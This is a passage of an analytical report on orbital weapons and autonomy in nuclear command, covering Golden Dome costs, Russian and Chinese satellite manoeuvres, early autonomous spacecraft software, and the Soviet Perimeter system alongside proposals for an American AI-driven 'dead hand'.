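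Without the interceptors, CBO's 20-year total falls to $448 billion, Defense One reported, so the interceptor layer accounts for about $740 billion. If each satellite lasted five years, keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 31,000 of them, at roughly $24 million each. That price is plausible for an armed spacecraft, so most of the expense comes from the number of satellites. If a rival launched eleven missiles instead of ten, the United States would need hundreds more interceptors to stop the extra one. CBO concluded that the system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

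The official estimate of $185 billion is less than half of what CBO expects the shield to cost without any interceptors in orbit. The official figure stops in 2035, only five years after the earliest date for buying interceptors, so it would leave out much of the cost of replacing them. The Pentagon can argue that CBO priced a different system, and CBO acknowledged that it had little information about the actual plan, which made a direct comparison difficult. Estimates by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, range from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, mainly because the number of interceptors varies. Even so, the Pentagon must be planning something much smaller than the shield in Trump's order, or expecting much lower prices, or both.

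Guetlein has been more cautious about the interceptors than about the rest of Golden Dome. In July 2025 he called them technically difficult but feasible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible*. In 2026 he maintained that they would work physically, but that it was unclear whether the country could afford them and build enough. He told lawmakers in April that boost-phase interceptors would not go into production unless they were affordable. In his written testimony, he argues that new technology will reduce the cost of each interception, but he gives no price for an interceptor.

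The 2027 flights can show whether the hardware works at all. Engineers would need about 300 successes in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that an interceptor works 99 times in 100, and they are unlikely to fire so many expensive prototypes. Even 300 tests would cover only the targets and decoys the engineers had thought of. An enemy could also attack the constellation first, and an explosion like the one simulated at Wisconsin and Princeton would threaten any interceptor without heavy radiation protection.

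The first stage of Golden Dome, due in 2028, has a narrower aim than Trump's order. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* and Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) both report that this stage is intended to deter a limited attack by a "rogue" state or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. Guetlein plans to rely largely on equipment the Pentagon already owns, so this stage could go ahead even if the orbiting interceptors failed their tests. The slider matters most in a decapitation strike, because the attack would come without warning and might kill the people with authority to move it.

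A lack of funding may stop the programme before any of the tests do. Most of Golden Dome's funding so far, about $25 billion, has come from a special budget law passed in 2025. Guetlein warned in August that there would be no Golden Dome without another such law, because a stopgap budget would give it almost nothing, according to Defense Daily's *Guetlein* (2026). Trump asked Congress for another $18 billion for fiscal year 2027. In November Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the programme might not get enough money.

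## Official disclosures and tracking of weapons in orbit

Golden Dome's interceptors are still prototypes, but the United States already has other weapons in orbit. Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, said so in a speech near Washington on 14 September 2026. His department includes the Space Force, which operates most American military satellites.

### What Meink announced and what he withheld

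Meink said that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons capable of defending the joint force" against hostile action. The "joint force" is all the American armed services acting together, and "space control" means preserving one's own use of space while denying it to an enemy. When asked to elaborate minutes later, he said the phrase was "very well thought out" and that he would only repeat it (Smith, 2026, *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*).

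At a briefing afterwards, Meink would not discuss the type of weapon or whether anyone had tested it, and he did not say how many there were or when they reached orbit, according to Stassis (2026) in *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*. He also left open whether their targets are in space or on Earth, according to WYSO's *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026). Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper citing an American magazine, reports that he declined to say whether they are kinetic, meaning that they physically strike their target. A Space Force spokesperson told ABC News, in *Air Force secretary acknowledges the US has weapons in space* (2026), that the weapons have both "offensive and defensive purposes", which goes further than Meink, who spoke of defence.

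Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, an American non-profit that surveys counterspace weapons every year, guesses that the weapons are jammers, which drown out a satellite's radio signals. The United States already has three acknowledged jamming systems on the ground, according to Hindustan Times' *US says it has weapons in orbit* (2026). A jammer in orbit 100 km from a geostationary satellite needs only about 1/130,000 of the power that one on the ground, 36,000 km away, needs to produce the same signal strength with the same antenna. In Kommersant's *Объявление космического масштаба* (2026), the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich guessed instead that the weapon could be a modified inspector satellite. Inspector satellites fly close to other spacecraft to examine them, and this one would be adapted to act against them. Meink has said nothing that rules out either guess.

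Meink cited deterrence as the reason both for speaking and for not saying more. These reasons make some sense, because a secret weapon can't deter an adversary, but an adversary who knew a jammer's frequencies could design satellites to resist it. General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, said "it was time" and pointed to Russian and Chinese advances, according to Novelly (2026), in *‘It was time’ to admit US has weapons in orbit*. Samson thinks the Space Force may also have wanted to establish itself as a fighting service. The change in tone had begun by April 2025, when General Whiting of Space Command openly called for weapons in space, as reported in TASS's *US SPACECOM chief urges Pentagon to deploy weapons in space*.

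Officials have disclosed little more since. On 4 November Schiess still would not describe the weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Space Force Chief Keeps Orbital Weapons Details Under Wraps*. On 1 December President Trump told reporters, "We test weapons in space." Meink then confirmed at a forum in California that tests had begun, according to Report.az's *США приступили к испытаниям вооружений в космосе* (2026). He did not say whether they involved the weapons he had announced in September.

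The claim is too vague for outsiders to check, but it is still fairly good evidence that some weapon exists, because the admission had a diplomatic downside after American officials had spent years accusing Russia and China of putting weapons in space. It is not evidence that the weapons use AI. Meink's speech did mention "AI-enabled threats", according to the U.S. Space Force's *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons* (2026), but he was describing threats to American forces. The spokesperson said that military commands direct the use of the weapons, which does not establish how much the weapons do by themselves after an order.

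### The Chinese and Russian responses

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun urged the United States to stop "preparing for war in outer space". He was also asked whether China had such weapons, but he did not answer that in the reply Global Times printed. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told the newspaper that China did not want an arms race but would keep "necessary countermeasures". Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that space must be free of all weapons and that Russia would keep promoting this position, according to Sputnik's *Outer Space Must Be Weapons-Free, Russia to Champion Said Goal* (2026).

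Samson had predicted that Russia and China would use the statement either to portray the United States as the aggressor or to justify their own weapons. But the statement cannot have caused the programmes that worry American officials, because both countries had already been practising close approaches in orbit for years.

### Measuring an orbit from the ground

A radar measures the distance to a satellite by timing an echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so an echo that returns after 10 milliseconds has come from 1,500 km away. A shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the satellite is approaching or receding, and the antenna gives its direction. A computer fits an orbit to many such measurements and predicts where the satellite will appear next. If the satellite appears somewhere else, it has probably fired its engine.

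Trackers can detect even a tiny engine burn if they wait, because the satellite drifts further from its predicted position over time. A satellite that speeds up rises into a slightly larger orbit, takes longer to complete each lap, and falls behind. After a time *t*, the gap is about 3Δ*v* × *t*, where Δ*v* is the change in speed. A change of one centimetre per second therefore produces a gap of about 2.6 km within a day. Air resistance also shifts low satellites by varying amounts, so trackers can mistake a small engine's gentle push for a change in the atmosphere.

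Radar works poorly at great distances because the echo weakens with the fourth power of the range. An object in geostationary orbit returns an echo about 1.7 million times weaker than the same object at 1,000 km. Trackers therefore rely mostly on telescopes for high orbits. They measure the satellite's position against the stars behind it, which gives a precise direction but no distance, so they need repeated observations to work out the orbit. An error of one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) is about 175 metres at geostationary height. Changes in brightness can also show that a satellite is tumbling, as with Cosmos 2553.

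A satellite's orbital plane, meaning the tilt and orientation of its orbit, can be better evidence of its purpose than its altitude. Raising a low satellite by 1 km takes a speed change of about half a metre per second, while tilting its plane by one degree takes about 130 metres per second, which is more than many small satellites could manage. Matching another satellite's plane uses little fuel if the launch happens when the Earth's rotation carries the launch site beneath that plane. A satellite that shares a plane with an American spy satellite is therefore unlikely to be there by accident. Clayton Swope of CSIS cited such placements as a reason Russia worries him most, according to Hindustan Times.

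### Russian satellites inside satellites

In the 1970s the Soviet Union fired a 23 mm cannon in orbit, the only gun known to have been fired in space. Soviet-era satellite interceptors stayed on duty until 1993, and Russia seems to have resumed such work in the 2010s. Radio Svoboda, the Russian-language service of US-funded Radio Free Europe, describes four cases in which a pair of satellites manoeuvred close to each other or to an American satellite.

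| Satellites | Launched | What trackers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2519 and 2521 | 2017 | The second came out of the first about a month after launch; they later approached to within a few kilometres of each other |
| Cosmos 2535 and 2536 | 2019 | They repeatedly closed and separated; twice, fragments flew off at high speed, but both satellites kept manoeuvring |
| Cosmos 2542 and 2543 | 2019 | Both pursued the American military satellite USA-245, which fired its engines to keep away; Cosmos 2543 later released an object at about 160 metres per second |
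| Cosmos 2558 and a smaller craft | 2022 | It followed the American reconnaissance satellite USA-326 from launch; in June 2025 it released a craft that went closer still |

The best evidence of a weapon in orbit is an object that the Russian satellite Cosmos 2543 released in July 2020 at 160 metres per second. Inspection satellites release smaller satellites at walking pace or less, because a faster one would fly past its subject. At 160 metres per second, a one-kilogram object would have nearly the energy of a heavy machine-gun bullet. The object does not seem to have been aimed at anything. Russia's defence ministry said that Cosmos 2543 had been inspecting another Russian satellite, which does not explain the speed. The Secure World Foundation counts two high-speed releases by Russia and considers them a sign that some of Russia's close-approach work is related to weapons.

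The evidence from June 2025 is weaker. DeAnna Burt, then in charge of Space Force operations, told Radio Svoboda that the United States believes the inner satellite is a "kinetic" killer that could damage another satellite or photograph it. The inner satellite did not attack. Burt reasoned that anyone planning to attack satellites would first practise finding and following them. That is sensible, but a country that only wanted good photographs of USA-326 would practise the same things.

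More recently, in the autumn of 2026, Russia's Cosmos 2612 manoeuvred near a radar satellite operated by ICEYE, a Finnish company whose images help Ukraine. Schiess interpreted this as a message that Russia has "a capability". If he is right, Russia wanted trackers to notice the manoeuvre, which achieved its purpose without an attack.

### China's "dogfighting" satellites

In March 2025 General Guetlein, then the second-highest officer in the Space Force, said that commercial trackers had observed five objects making controlled manoeuvres in and out and around one another. He called this "dogfighting in space". The Space Force later said the manoeuvres took place in low Earth orbit in 2024 and involved five Chinese satellites: three Shiyan-24C satellites, Shijian-6 05A and Shijian-6 05B.

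The comparison with fighter aircraft is misleading because a fighter turns by pushing against the air, while a satellite keeps to its orbit unless it uses fuel. Some of the circling requires no fuel. If two satellites take the same time to orbit the Earth but one has a slightly more elongated orbit, it will seem to circle the other once per orbit, or about every 95 minutes in low orbit. Entering and leaving such a formation takes well-timed burns, and doing it with five satellites takes skill, but inspecting or refuelling satellites in orbit takes the same skill. Guetlein did not report that any of the five had attacked or rehearsed an attack.

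In January 2022, China's Shijian-21 spacecraft took hold of a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it out of geostationary orbit. Removing the dead satellite was useful, but a spacecraft that can do this might also drag away a working one. Burt named this as the Chinese technology that worries American officers most.

### The reported Chinese test of October 2026

On 1 December 2026 Reuters reported that China had tested a weapon in low orbit in late October. Its sources described a system that could strike another satellite with a projectile. But in a second Reuters report three days later, carried by The Straits Times as *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, three unnamed people said that the satellite Shiyan-33 had fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth. They did not know, or did not say, whether it hit. The two reports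 are compatible, because an interceptor that can hit a missile coasting through space could probably hit a satellite too.

Fakti.bg's *China Tests Orbital Weapon to Intercept a Missile* (2026) reports that China has fired at a missile from orbit. If the report is right, China has already done what the United States does not plan to do until Golden Dome's later tests. According to the article, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said China's boldness had surprised him.

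A Pentagon official confirmed to Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, that the department knew of a Chinese "space weapon test", but did not say what kind. ABC News' *China tested space weapon in October* (2026) relies on two sources of its own, though they may have read the same intelligence as the people who spoke to Reuters. China's embassy in Washington said it was unaware of any test, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says China Tested Space Weapon in Low-Earth Orbit*. Chinese state media describe Shiyan-33 as a scientific satellite that studies the space environment.

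Tracking adds some independent support. LeoLabs' radars recorded several small changes in Shiyan-33's altitude at around the time of the test. Trevithick (2026) reports in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* that the satellite's path also matches a missile test from Taiyuan in northern China on 31 October. A satellite in low orbit is within 1,000 km of any one launch site only about 1 per cent of the time, so the match is suggestive, but nobody has confirmed that the two events are connected. Two of Reuters' sources said the test left no dangerous debris. The projectile could still have hit its target, because a missile falls back to Earth and most of its wreckage would fall with it.

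The American company Vantor photographed Shiyan-33 from other satellites in August and November. *Китай активировал военный спутник SHIYAN-33* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, says the pictures show swivelling thrusters, sensors and, behind an antenna, insulation that may protect heat-sensitive equipment. These details fit a satellite built to manoeuvre, but many harmless satellites also have thrusters and insulation. Vantor's chief executive, Dan Smoot, argued that knowing a satellite's position is no longer enough and that analysts must also understand what it can do. His company sells such pictures, but his point is fair.

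### Why motion does not reveal who decided

A satellite may approach another to photograph, refuel, tow or ram it, and the first hours of each approach could produce identical tracks. In 2025, telescope operators watched the Chinese satellites Shijian-21 and Shijian-25 merge into a single point of light in geostationary orbit. Analysts concluded that the two had docked, probably to transfer fuel, but the telescopes could not detect a fuel transfer.

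Tracking data show even less about whether people or software chose a manoeuvre. Usually, people on the ground calculate a burn and send the satellite a timed command, and the engine fires at that time, often when the satellite is out of contact. Software on board could also choose the burn, using the satellite's own sensors. Radar would measure the same change of speed in either case.

A satellite's reaction time could help show whether its maneuvers are controlled by onboard software or from the ground. If its target dodged without warning and the satellite followed within a minute, far from any ground station, onboard software would be the most likely explanation. A relay satellite might still have carried an order from the ground. No such case is publicly known for the Russian and Chinese satellites described above.

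Thousands of civilian satellites already choose some of their own manoeuvres. SpaceX's Starlink satellites receive warnings of possible collisions and decide on board how to avoid them. They made about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025. Trackers know only from SpaceX's own statements that software chose these manoeuvres.

### Software that has flown real spacecraft

NASA first gave an AI program control of a spacecraft in May 1999. The program, Remote Agent, controlled the probe Deep Space 1 for parts of a week, planning its activities and diagnosing simulated faults. It used logical rules, not machine learning. During the first run, it failed to switch off the engine on time because two of its parts were each waiting for the other, a timing error that had never appeared in ground tests. Controllers stopped the experiment, found the cause within hours, and completed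 the remaining goals later that week.

In April 2005 NASA sent a spacecraft called DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) to approach an old American communications satellite autonomously. DART could not receive commands from the ground. Its navigation software miscalculated its position and speed, causing it to use too much fuel and bump into the satellite, though both spacecraft survived. The collision supports the case for a human on the loop, because controllers on the ground could not have stopped the approach even if they had seen the error.

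Two years later the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, succeeded with Orbital Express, in which one spacecraft autonomously captured another with a robotic arm. DARPA had designed the two spacecraft to fit together, whereas an enemy satellite would have no handle designed for the arm to grip and might move away.

Controllers that learned their task are more recent. Engineers usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions in simulation and gradually favours those that score well. In May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory used such a controller to move an Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm wide that flies with fans inside the International Space Station. That October, a team at the University of Würzburg in Germany used a controller trained only in simulation to turn InnoCube, a satellite about the size of a loaf of bread. In a test of about nine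 minutes, the controller used the satellite's internal wheels to point it in the required direction.

The Würzburg trial showed that a controller trained on the ground can work on real hardware in orbit, where friction and sensor errors differ from those in the simulation. But the controller only turned the satellite, which does not change its orbit. The Astrobee did travel, but only within a cabin, at low speed and with astronauts nearby.

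### Pursuit contests in simulation

In simulators, AI has come closer to performing a weapon's task. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the American military, set up a public contest based on Kerbal Space Program, a video game with fairly realistic orbital mechanics. In one task, the entrant's program steers a spacecraft to catch another that is trying to get away. In another, the spacecraft must reach a target while avoiding a guard, and in a third, it must move between its target and the Sun. The pursuit score depends on how close the spacecraft gets, how well it matches the other's speed, and how much fuel and time it uses.

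*Language Models are Spacecraft Operators* (Rodriguez-Fernandez, Carrasco and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model entered in a competition to fly spacecraft in a game. At each step, the team's program wrote a text prompt giving the two spacecraft's positions and speeds and the fuel and time remaining. The model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, output a direction in which to fire the engine, and the program carried out the command. The team gave the model worked examples and trained it further on recordings of earlier flights. Their entry came second, behind a conventional method based on equations.

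The result is surprising for a model trained mainly to continue text, and current models are far more capable. But the contest left out much of what makes pursuit hard. The game supplied exact positions, while a real pursuer would have to estimate them from camera images, where the target might be a few bright pixels against the glare of the Earth. Second place in a small public contest is also weak evidence of how often the model would fail.

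*Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safe Satellite Docking* (2022), by Dunlap, Mote and colleagues, describes a safeguard for learned controllers, a checking program placed between the controller and the engine. The checker replaces any proposed burn that would break a rule, such as a speed limit that tightens as the two spacecraft get closer. Such a checker could have prevented DART's collision only if it had received correct positions. It also cannot determine whether the spacecraft has approached the right satellite, and approaching the wrong one is the more serious mistake for a weapon.

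The effect of a language model's response delay would depend on how fast the attacking spacecraft closes on its target. If the model takes two seconds to answer, a spacecraft closing at one metre per second moves two metres in that time, and one closing at 10 km per second moves 20 km. A language model could therefore plausibly plan a slow approach over several hours, but the last moments of a high-speed interception would need a much faster controller.

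None of the spacecraft in these trials carried a weapon, and none of the real ones pursued a target that was trying to escape, so the trials fell well short of demonstrating an AI-enabled weapon. But an orbital weapon does not need AI. The Soviet interceptors of the 1970s homed in on their targets by radar, with electronics far simpler than a modern phone's. AI would be more useful for steering dozens of armed satellites at once, when ground crews could not plan each engine burn.

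## Written proposals and speculation without known hardware

American officials have considered nuclear-capable bombers that could fly without a crew, Chinese engineers have drawn up a design for a torpedo reactor, and two American deterrence specialists want software to be able to order nuclear retaliation. None of these ideas is known to have produced a weapon, but the Soviet Union did build a partial precedent for automatic retaliation, the Perimeter system.

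### Bombers without crews

The B-21 Raider, the US Air Force's new stealth bomber, can carry nuclear weapons. Its original requirements included at least a stated desire for a pilot-optional mode, according to TWZ's *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot*. TWZ's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities* describes the aircraft as designed to leave that option open. Flights without a pilot aboard would not require AI, since a crew on the ground could fly the bomber by radio.

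The Air Force also considered replacing one of the B-21's two pilots with a weapons officer. Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Reviews B-21 Crew Structure for Long Missions* argued that this would make sense only if software did much of the routine flying, and that the same software could support uncrewed flights. Officials still described such flights as a later step. On 9 July 2026 the Air Force chose two pilots, but it did not release its criteria, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The Air Force's announcement, *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*, mentions neither nuclear missions nor uncrewed flight, so it does not rule out a crewless B-21 later.

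Officials have been clearer about nuclear missions. Before the bomber had its present name, a senior defence official told Popular Science, for its article *What's So Scary About A Nuclear-Armed Drone?*, that drones were unlikely to fly in the heavily defended airspace where a nuclear bomber might have to go. The official added that crewed aircraft land where their pilots want them to. Iran had captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, probably by jamming its link and feeding it false coordinates. General Robin Rand, who then commanded the nuclear bombers, told Congress in 2016 that he liked having a person in the loop, especially for nuclear missions. One of his predecessors, James Kowalski, was less firm, telling reporters that he had seen no good argument for an uncrewed bomber but was not "particularly vested either way", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

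A state might want an uncrewed nuclear bomber for its endurance. B-2 crews flew for about 37 hours to bomb Iran in June 2025, but a bomber without a crew could stay up for as long as tankers kept refuelling it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, suggest that a state might use long-endurance nuclear drones to signal in a crisis or to protect its second strike. They also point out that a government afraid of a coup might prefer weapons that a few trusted people could control. But they warn that someone could hack such an aircraft or that it could slip out of control.

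An uncrewed bomber would be easier to control than Poseidon. It could wait outside enemy airspace and turn back unless it received an order to continue, which is how crewed nuclear bombers are supposed to operate. But after that order, a crew can still notice that something is wrong, while an uncrewed bomber that had lost its link could only follow its software.

### A nuclear engine without a nuclear warhead

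In July 2022 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported on a paper by Guo Jian and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy. They proposed a small, disposable reactor for an uncrewed vehicle the size of an ordinary torpedo. The vehicle would travel at more than 30 knots (56 km/h) for 200 hours, enough to cover about 11,000 km. It would drop the reactor on the seabed near the target and finish the attack on battery power.

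News reports compared the design to a miniature Poseidon, but the researchers intended it for conventional attacks. A reactor gives a torpedo range and a nuclear warhead gives it explosive power, and a torpedo can have either without the other. The Soviet T-15 had a thermonuclear warhead and ran on a battery. The Chinese design has a reactor and a conventional warhead, so only its propulsion would be nuclear.

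An American commander who detected such a torpedo in mid-Pacific would have no way to know whether its warhead was nuclear, and might assume it was. But the paper is weak evidence that the Chinese navy wants the weapon. Engineers publish many designs that nobody builds, and no prototype of this one has appeared in public.

### Nuclear-armed drones and swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. Discussions of nuclear-armed swarms are speculation, and no government appears to have publicly proposed one. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a worried state might build nuclear-armed drones, or torpedoes that could evade defences or choose targets, but they treat these weapons mostly as a source of danger. Hruby lists what such weapons would have to do, including recognise targets reliably, plan routes without GPS and resist cyberattacks.

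Even the lightest nuclear warhead the United States ever fielded, the W54 of the 1960s, weighed about 23 kg, too much for the small, cheap drones that people usually have in mind. One warhead's explosion could also destroy or blind nearby drones, so they would have to attack far apart or at different times and would lose much of the benefit of cooperating. Each additional armed drone would also add a warhead that could crash or fall into enemy hands.

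It would make more sense to put a nuclear warhead on one drone and use the rest as decoys and jammers. A defender would then have to treat every drone as nuclear, even in a purely conventional swarm.

### How Perimeter worked

Soviet planners feared that an American surprise attack would kill the leadership before it could order retaliation. Perimeter was their backup, and it went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes the sequence of commands, and other accounts fill in the later steps:

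1. In peacetime the missiles physically cannot carry out a launch order. In a crisis, the leaders send a "preliminary command" that makes a launch possible and authorises a reserve command post to order one under certain conditions.
2. The reserve post must establish that nuclear weapons have exploded on the country's territory and that it has lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post.
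3. Duty officers in a deep bunker can then launch the command rockets, which carry radio transmitters. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, puts the number of officers at three.
4. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting launch codes.
5. The surviving missiles receive the codes and launch without any action by their local crews.

The Soviet Union tested the relay on 13 November 1984. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the test from interviews with people who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. A radio station near Moscow sent the order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test range. In flight, the rocket relayed it to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which launched towards Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, but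 mistook them for an ordinary exercise.

The preliminary command makes the system less reckless than it sounds. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could send the command and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if an attack killed everyone in the Kremlin. Without this backup, the leader would have had more reason to launch at once.

### How automatic it was

Witnesses agree that the last step was automatic. They disagree about whether a person had to decide to launch the command rockets.

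In a 1992 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, gave the most alarming version. He said that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the rockets without anyone pushing a button. When asked whether an earthquake might set the system off, he replied that it was switched off except in a crisis. Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviet Union had explored automatic triggers but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) note in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that several other interviewees sided with Korobushin.

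The duty officers' role is also uncertain. In Blair's account, a small team only carried out "certain mechanical procedures". The journalist David Hoffman, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, wrote that the officers "could launch" the rockets once the conditions were met, which suggests they might also have refused. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the system as delegating launch authority to a lower-level official.

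A 1985 document is better evidence than any of these recollections. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. He is unlikely to have written this if Perimeter, which entered service that year, had already been such a system. Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) concludes that the Soviet Union never built one. Podvig's 2025 paper also finds that Perimeter never operated in an automatic mode, but adds that outsiders don't know how much freedom the officers had.

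There is even less evidence about Perimeter's current state. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in 2018 that it was working and had been improved, but a retired colonel, Mikhail Timoshenko, had written that Russia took it off duty in 1995. Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, which translates both, notes that Yesin did not mention any sensors or explain how the system is switched on.

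### The call for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had both worked on nuclear weapons policy for the US government or military, proposed an American counterpart in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019). They start from the shrinking time between the detection of an attack and its arrival. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have needed hours to reach the United States. A missile fired from a submarine takes about 15 minutes, and they quote an engineer who expects as little as six minutes' warning of a hypersonic cruise missile. A president might be dead or cut off before giving an order, and an enemy who expected this might be tempted to attack.

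They considered three other solutions. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent. Or it could place its own missiles close to its rivals, so that they too had little time to respond and might agree to arms control. Each had serious drawbacks, so they suggested an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces to carry it out.

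This would go further than Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions, because the American system would act on its own assessment of weapons still in flight. A false alarm could therefore start a war before any explosion had confirmed an attack. Lowther and McGiffin conceded that AI was "no panacea" and that a system able to learn would be hard to build, because there is no chance to practise nuclear war.

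They gave a fuller design five years later in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Soon after taking office, the president would work with advisers to choose a response to each possible attack. In manual mode, the software would analyse the warning data and remind the president of the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on in a crisis, the software would authorise that response itself. The United States would tell its adversary that automatic mode was on, much as Belyakov had wanted the Soviet Union to do.

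### Objections and replies

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes that warning times have shrunk. Russia's Avangard, a gliding warhead, is slower than an ordinary missile over a long route. Poseidon could not reach the bomber and missile headquarters in Nebraska, and submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. These are good points about the Russian weapons that Lowther and McGiffin listed, but they do not solve the older problem of a missile fired from a submarine near the coast.

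Data quality is a harder problem for the proposal. An adversary would try to deceive American sensors before a war and destroy them once it began. O'Brien contrasts this with the board game Go, Lowther and McGiffin's example of what AI can master, in which the program always has the correct position of every stone. Like Golden Dome's software, a warning system would also have to be trained on simulated attacks, a risk that the political scientist Michael Horowitz pointed out to Field.

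Lowther and McGiffin answered in 2024 that existing sensors already collect plenty of data for narrower tasks, such as recognising the heat of a launch. Several differently designed algorithms would also have to agree before any assessment went forward, and a person would step in if they disagreed. That would help, but how much depends on whether the algorithms make different mistakes. Suppose each of three algorithms raises a false alarm in one case in 1,000. If their errors are independent, all three will raise a false alarm together once in a billion cases. If one error in 100 comes from something that fools all of them, such as a faulty sensor, this will happen about once in 100,000 cases, or 10,000 times as often.

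The United States already guards against shared errors by checking satellite warnings with radar, and Lowther and McGiffin would keep that practice. But radar detects a missile later than satellites do, so the check uses up some of the time the system is supposed to save.

Keeping a person involved also has a weakness, because the person may trust the machine too much. Field describes a study in which pilots said they would not trust an automatic engine-fire warning without other signs of fire. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they remembered signs that had not been there. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov judged that a Soviet satellite warning of five American missiles was false. Horowitz worries that an officer who relied on a machine as the pilots did would not have done the same. This objection also applies to the manual mode, because a president with a few minutes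 left to decide may accept the option on the screen.

Choosing responses in advance is also a problem because the software would match an attack to the closest scenario on the president's list, while the right response may depend on something no list contains, such as a phone call from Moscow explaining that one missile was launched by accident. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders could choose not to retaliate, and might have chosen that after a single explosion. Lowther and McGiffin could add "wait" to the list of responses, but the more often the system waited, the less it would differ from the present one.

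The central disagreement is whether the United States needs to respond within minutes. Horowitz thinks it does not, because enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate later. American missile submarines at sea are the main reason to believe this. Lowther and McGiffin reply that waiting for a second strike means accepting a first one, with enormous loss of life. But automatic retaliation could save those people only by deterring the attack, so it helps only against an enemy who believes that the submarines would never receive an order to fire.

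There are simpler ways to deal with that enemy. O'Brien suggests more mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, or sealed letters aboard submarines telling their captains what to do if the government is gone. Britain already uses such letters. Blair wrote that, at least from the 1950s to the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with Washington and saw signs of nuclear explosions. Delegation risks an unauthorised launch, but it leaves the decision with someone who can doubt the evidence.

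Washington has not adopted the proposal, though people still debate it. AI may be entering the detection part of the process anyway. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) cites contracts and officials' statements to argue that the US military is using more AI to predict missile launches and find ways to stop them beforehand. This software is not a dead hand, because it has no authority to order a launch.

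### How two claims grew

Blair's 1993 article, one of the first public accounts of Perimeter in English, is a major source of the belief that Russia has a machine that would start a nuclear war by itself. Blair reported that the General Staff had to activate the system and that a small team had to be present. But the memorable parts of the article were his description of Perimeter as a "doomsday machine" and his claim that it could launch thousands of warheads "automatically".

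In September 2009 the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who had interviewed former Soviet officials, said in a radio interview carried by KPBS (2009) that someone in the defence ministry had to turn Perimeter on. Twelve days later, UPI's *U.S. unaware of Soviet 'doomsday machine'* (2009) drew on another interview with Thompson and described a machine that "an elaborate system of sensors" would trigger. The Moscow Times (2020) later cited reports of a system that would "automatically trigger" missile launches. The UPI and Moscow Times descriptions leave out the switch and the duty officers, and they treat the disputed trigger as a fact. Calling Perimeter an AI is also a mistake, because the known accounts describe a few fixed conditions and 1980s electronics.

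The American proposal changed more quickly in the retelling. Two weeks after it appeared, Field's article had a headline saying that experts wanted AI to control nuclear weapons, and its opening described their solution as giving AI "control over the launch button". Lowther and McGiffin had written that the United States "may need" such a system, with responses chosen by the president, and that choosing among their options was not their main concern. Field described the alternatives further down. Lowther and McGiffin were partly responsible for the confusion, because they had also written that the system "would determine the response".

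### What better evidence would look like

New evidence would be useful only if it concerned the disputed part of each idea. A contract for better B-21 autopilots, for example, would show little about nuclear missions.

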